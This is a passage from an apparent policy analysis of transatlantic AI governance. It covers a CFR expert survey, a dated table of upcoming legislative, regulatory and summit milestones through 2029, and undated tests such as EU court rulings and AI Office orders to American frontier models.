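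The CFR survey is weak evidence about an allied standard. Its questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines full coherence as "all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms", so even a strict allied standard would score low if China stayed out. Of the respondents who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America and only 5 percent in Europe.

One of its results is still awkward for anyone who wants the allies to go first. When asked who would most likely have driven a binding global framework if one emerged by 2035, respondents chose a US-China agreement more often than any other option, including "the United States and close partners."

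### Dates that will test the forecast

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Congress settles the annual defense bill | Whether it includes the MATCH Act or a renewal of Section 702 |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 in Miami | Staff and alert thresholds for the incident channel |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies must have hired auditors under the Joint Commitment | Who the auditors are and whether any company is late |
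| End of 2026 | European Parliament's deadline for Washington to carry out the trade deal | Whether the EU suspends it |
| Early January 2027 | The new Congress meets, and unpassed bills lapse | Whether a frontier AI bill returns with more Republican sponsors |
| January 2027 or later | Proposed American tariffs for excess capacity could start | Whether the total on European goods exceeds 15 percent |
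| Early March 2027 | Next expected meeting of the AI Board, where EU governments discuss the AI Act | Whether the AI Office moves from questions to evaluations |
| 17 March 2027 | The last approved collection under Section 702 ends | Whether a statute or an executive order replaces it |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | Whether testing and incident reports return to the agenda |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties start | Whether the EU postpones them again |
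| January 2029 | A new US president takes office | Whether agreements based on executive action continue |

The EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the midterm elections, hoping that a weaker Trump will make one easier to reach, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, but that it would take time. Congress could pass a testing law only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

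The Geneva summit may be less useful than its date suggests. The Swiss announced it at a UN dialogue in July, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) describes Swiss priorities that include helping developing countries take part in AI and connecting rules with science and practical uses. The summit could easily produce another long list of signatures. In 2027 Britain also chairs the G20, which gives Burnham a better place than Geneva to seek his global agreement. The United States chairs the G7 that year and could keep the subject off its agenda.

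Several important tests have no set date. The Court of Justice could rule on Latombe's appeal over the Data Privacy Framework at any time, and Schrems has yet to file his new case. USTR could open the investigation that Trump promised over the Google fine, and Airbus could test the aircraft truce by asking for launch aid for a new airliner. The most direct test will come when the AI Office first orders a change to an American frontier model.
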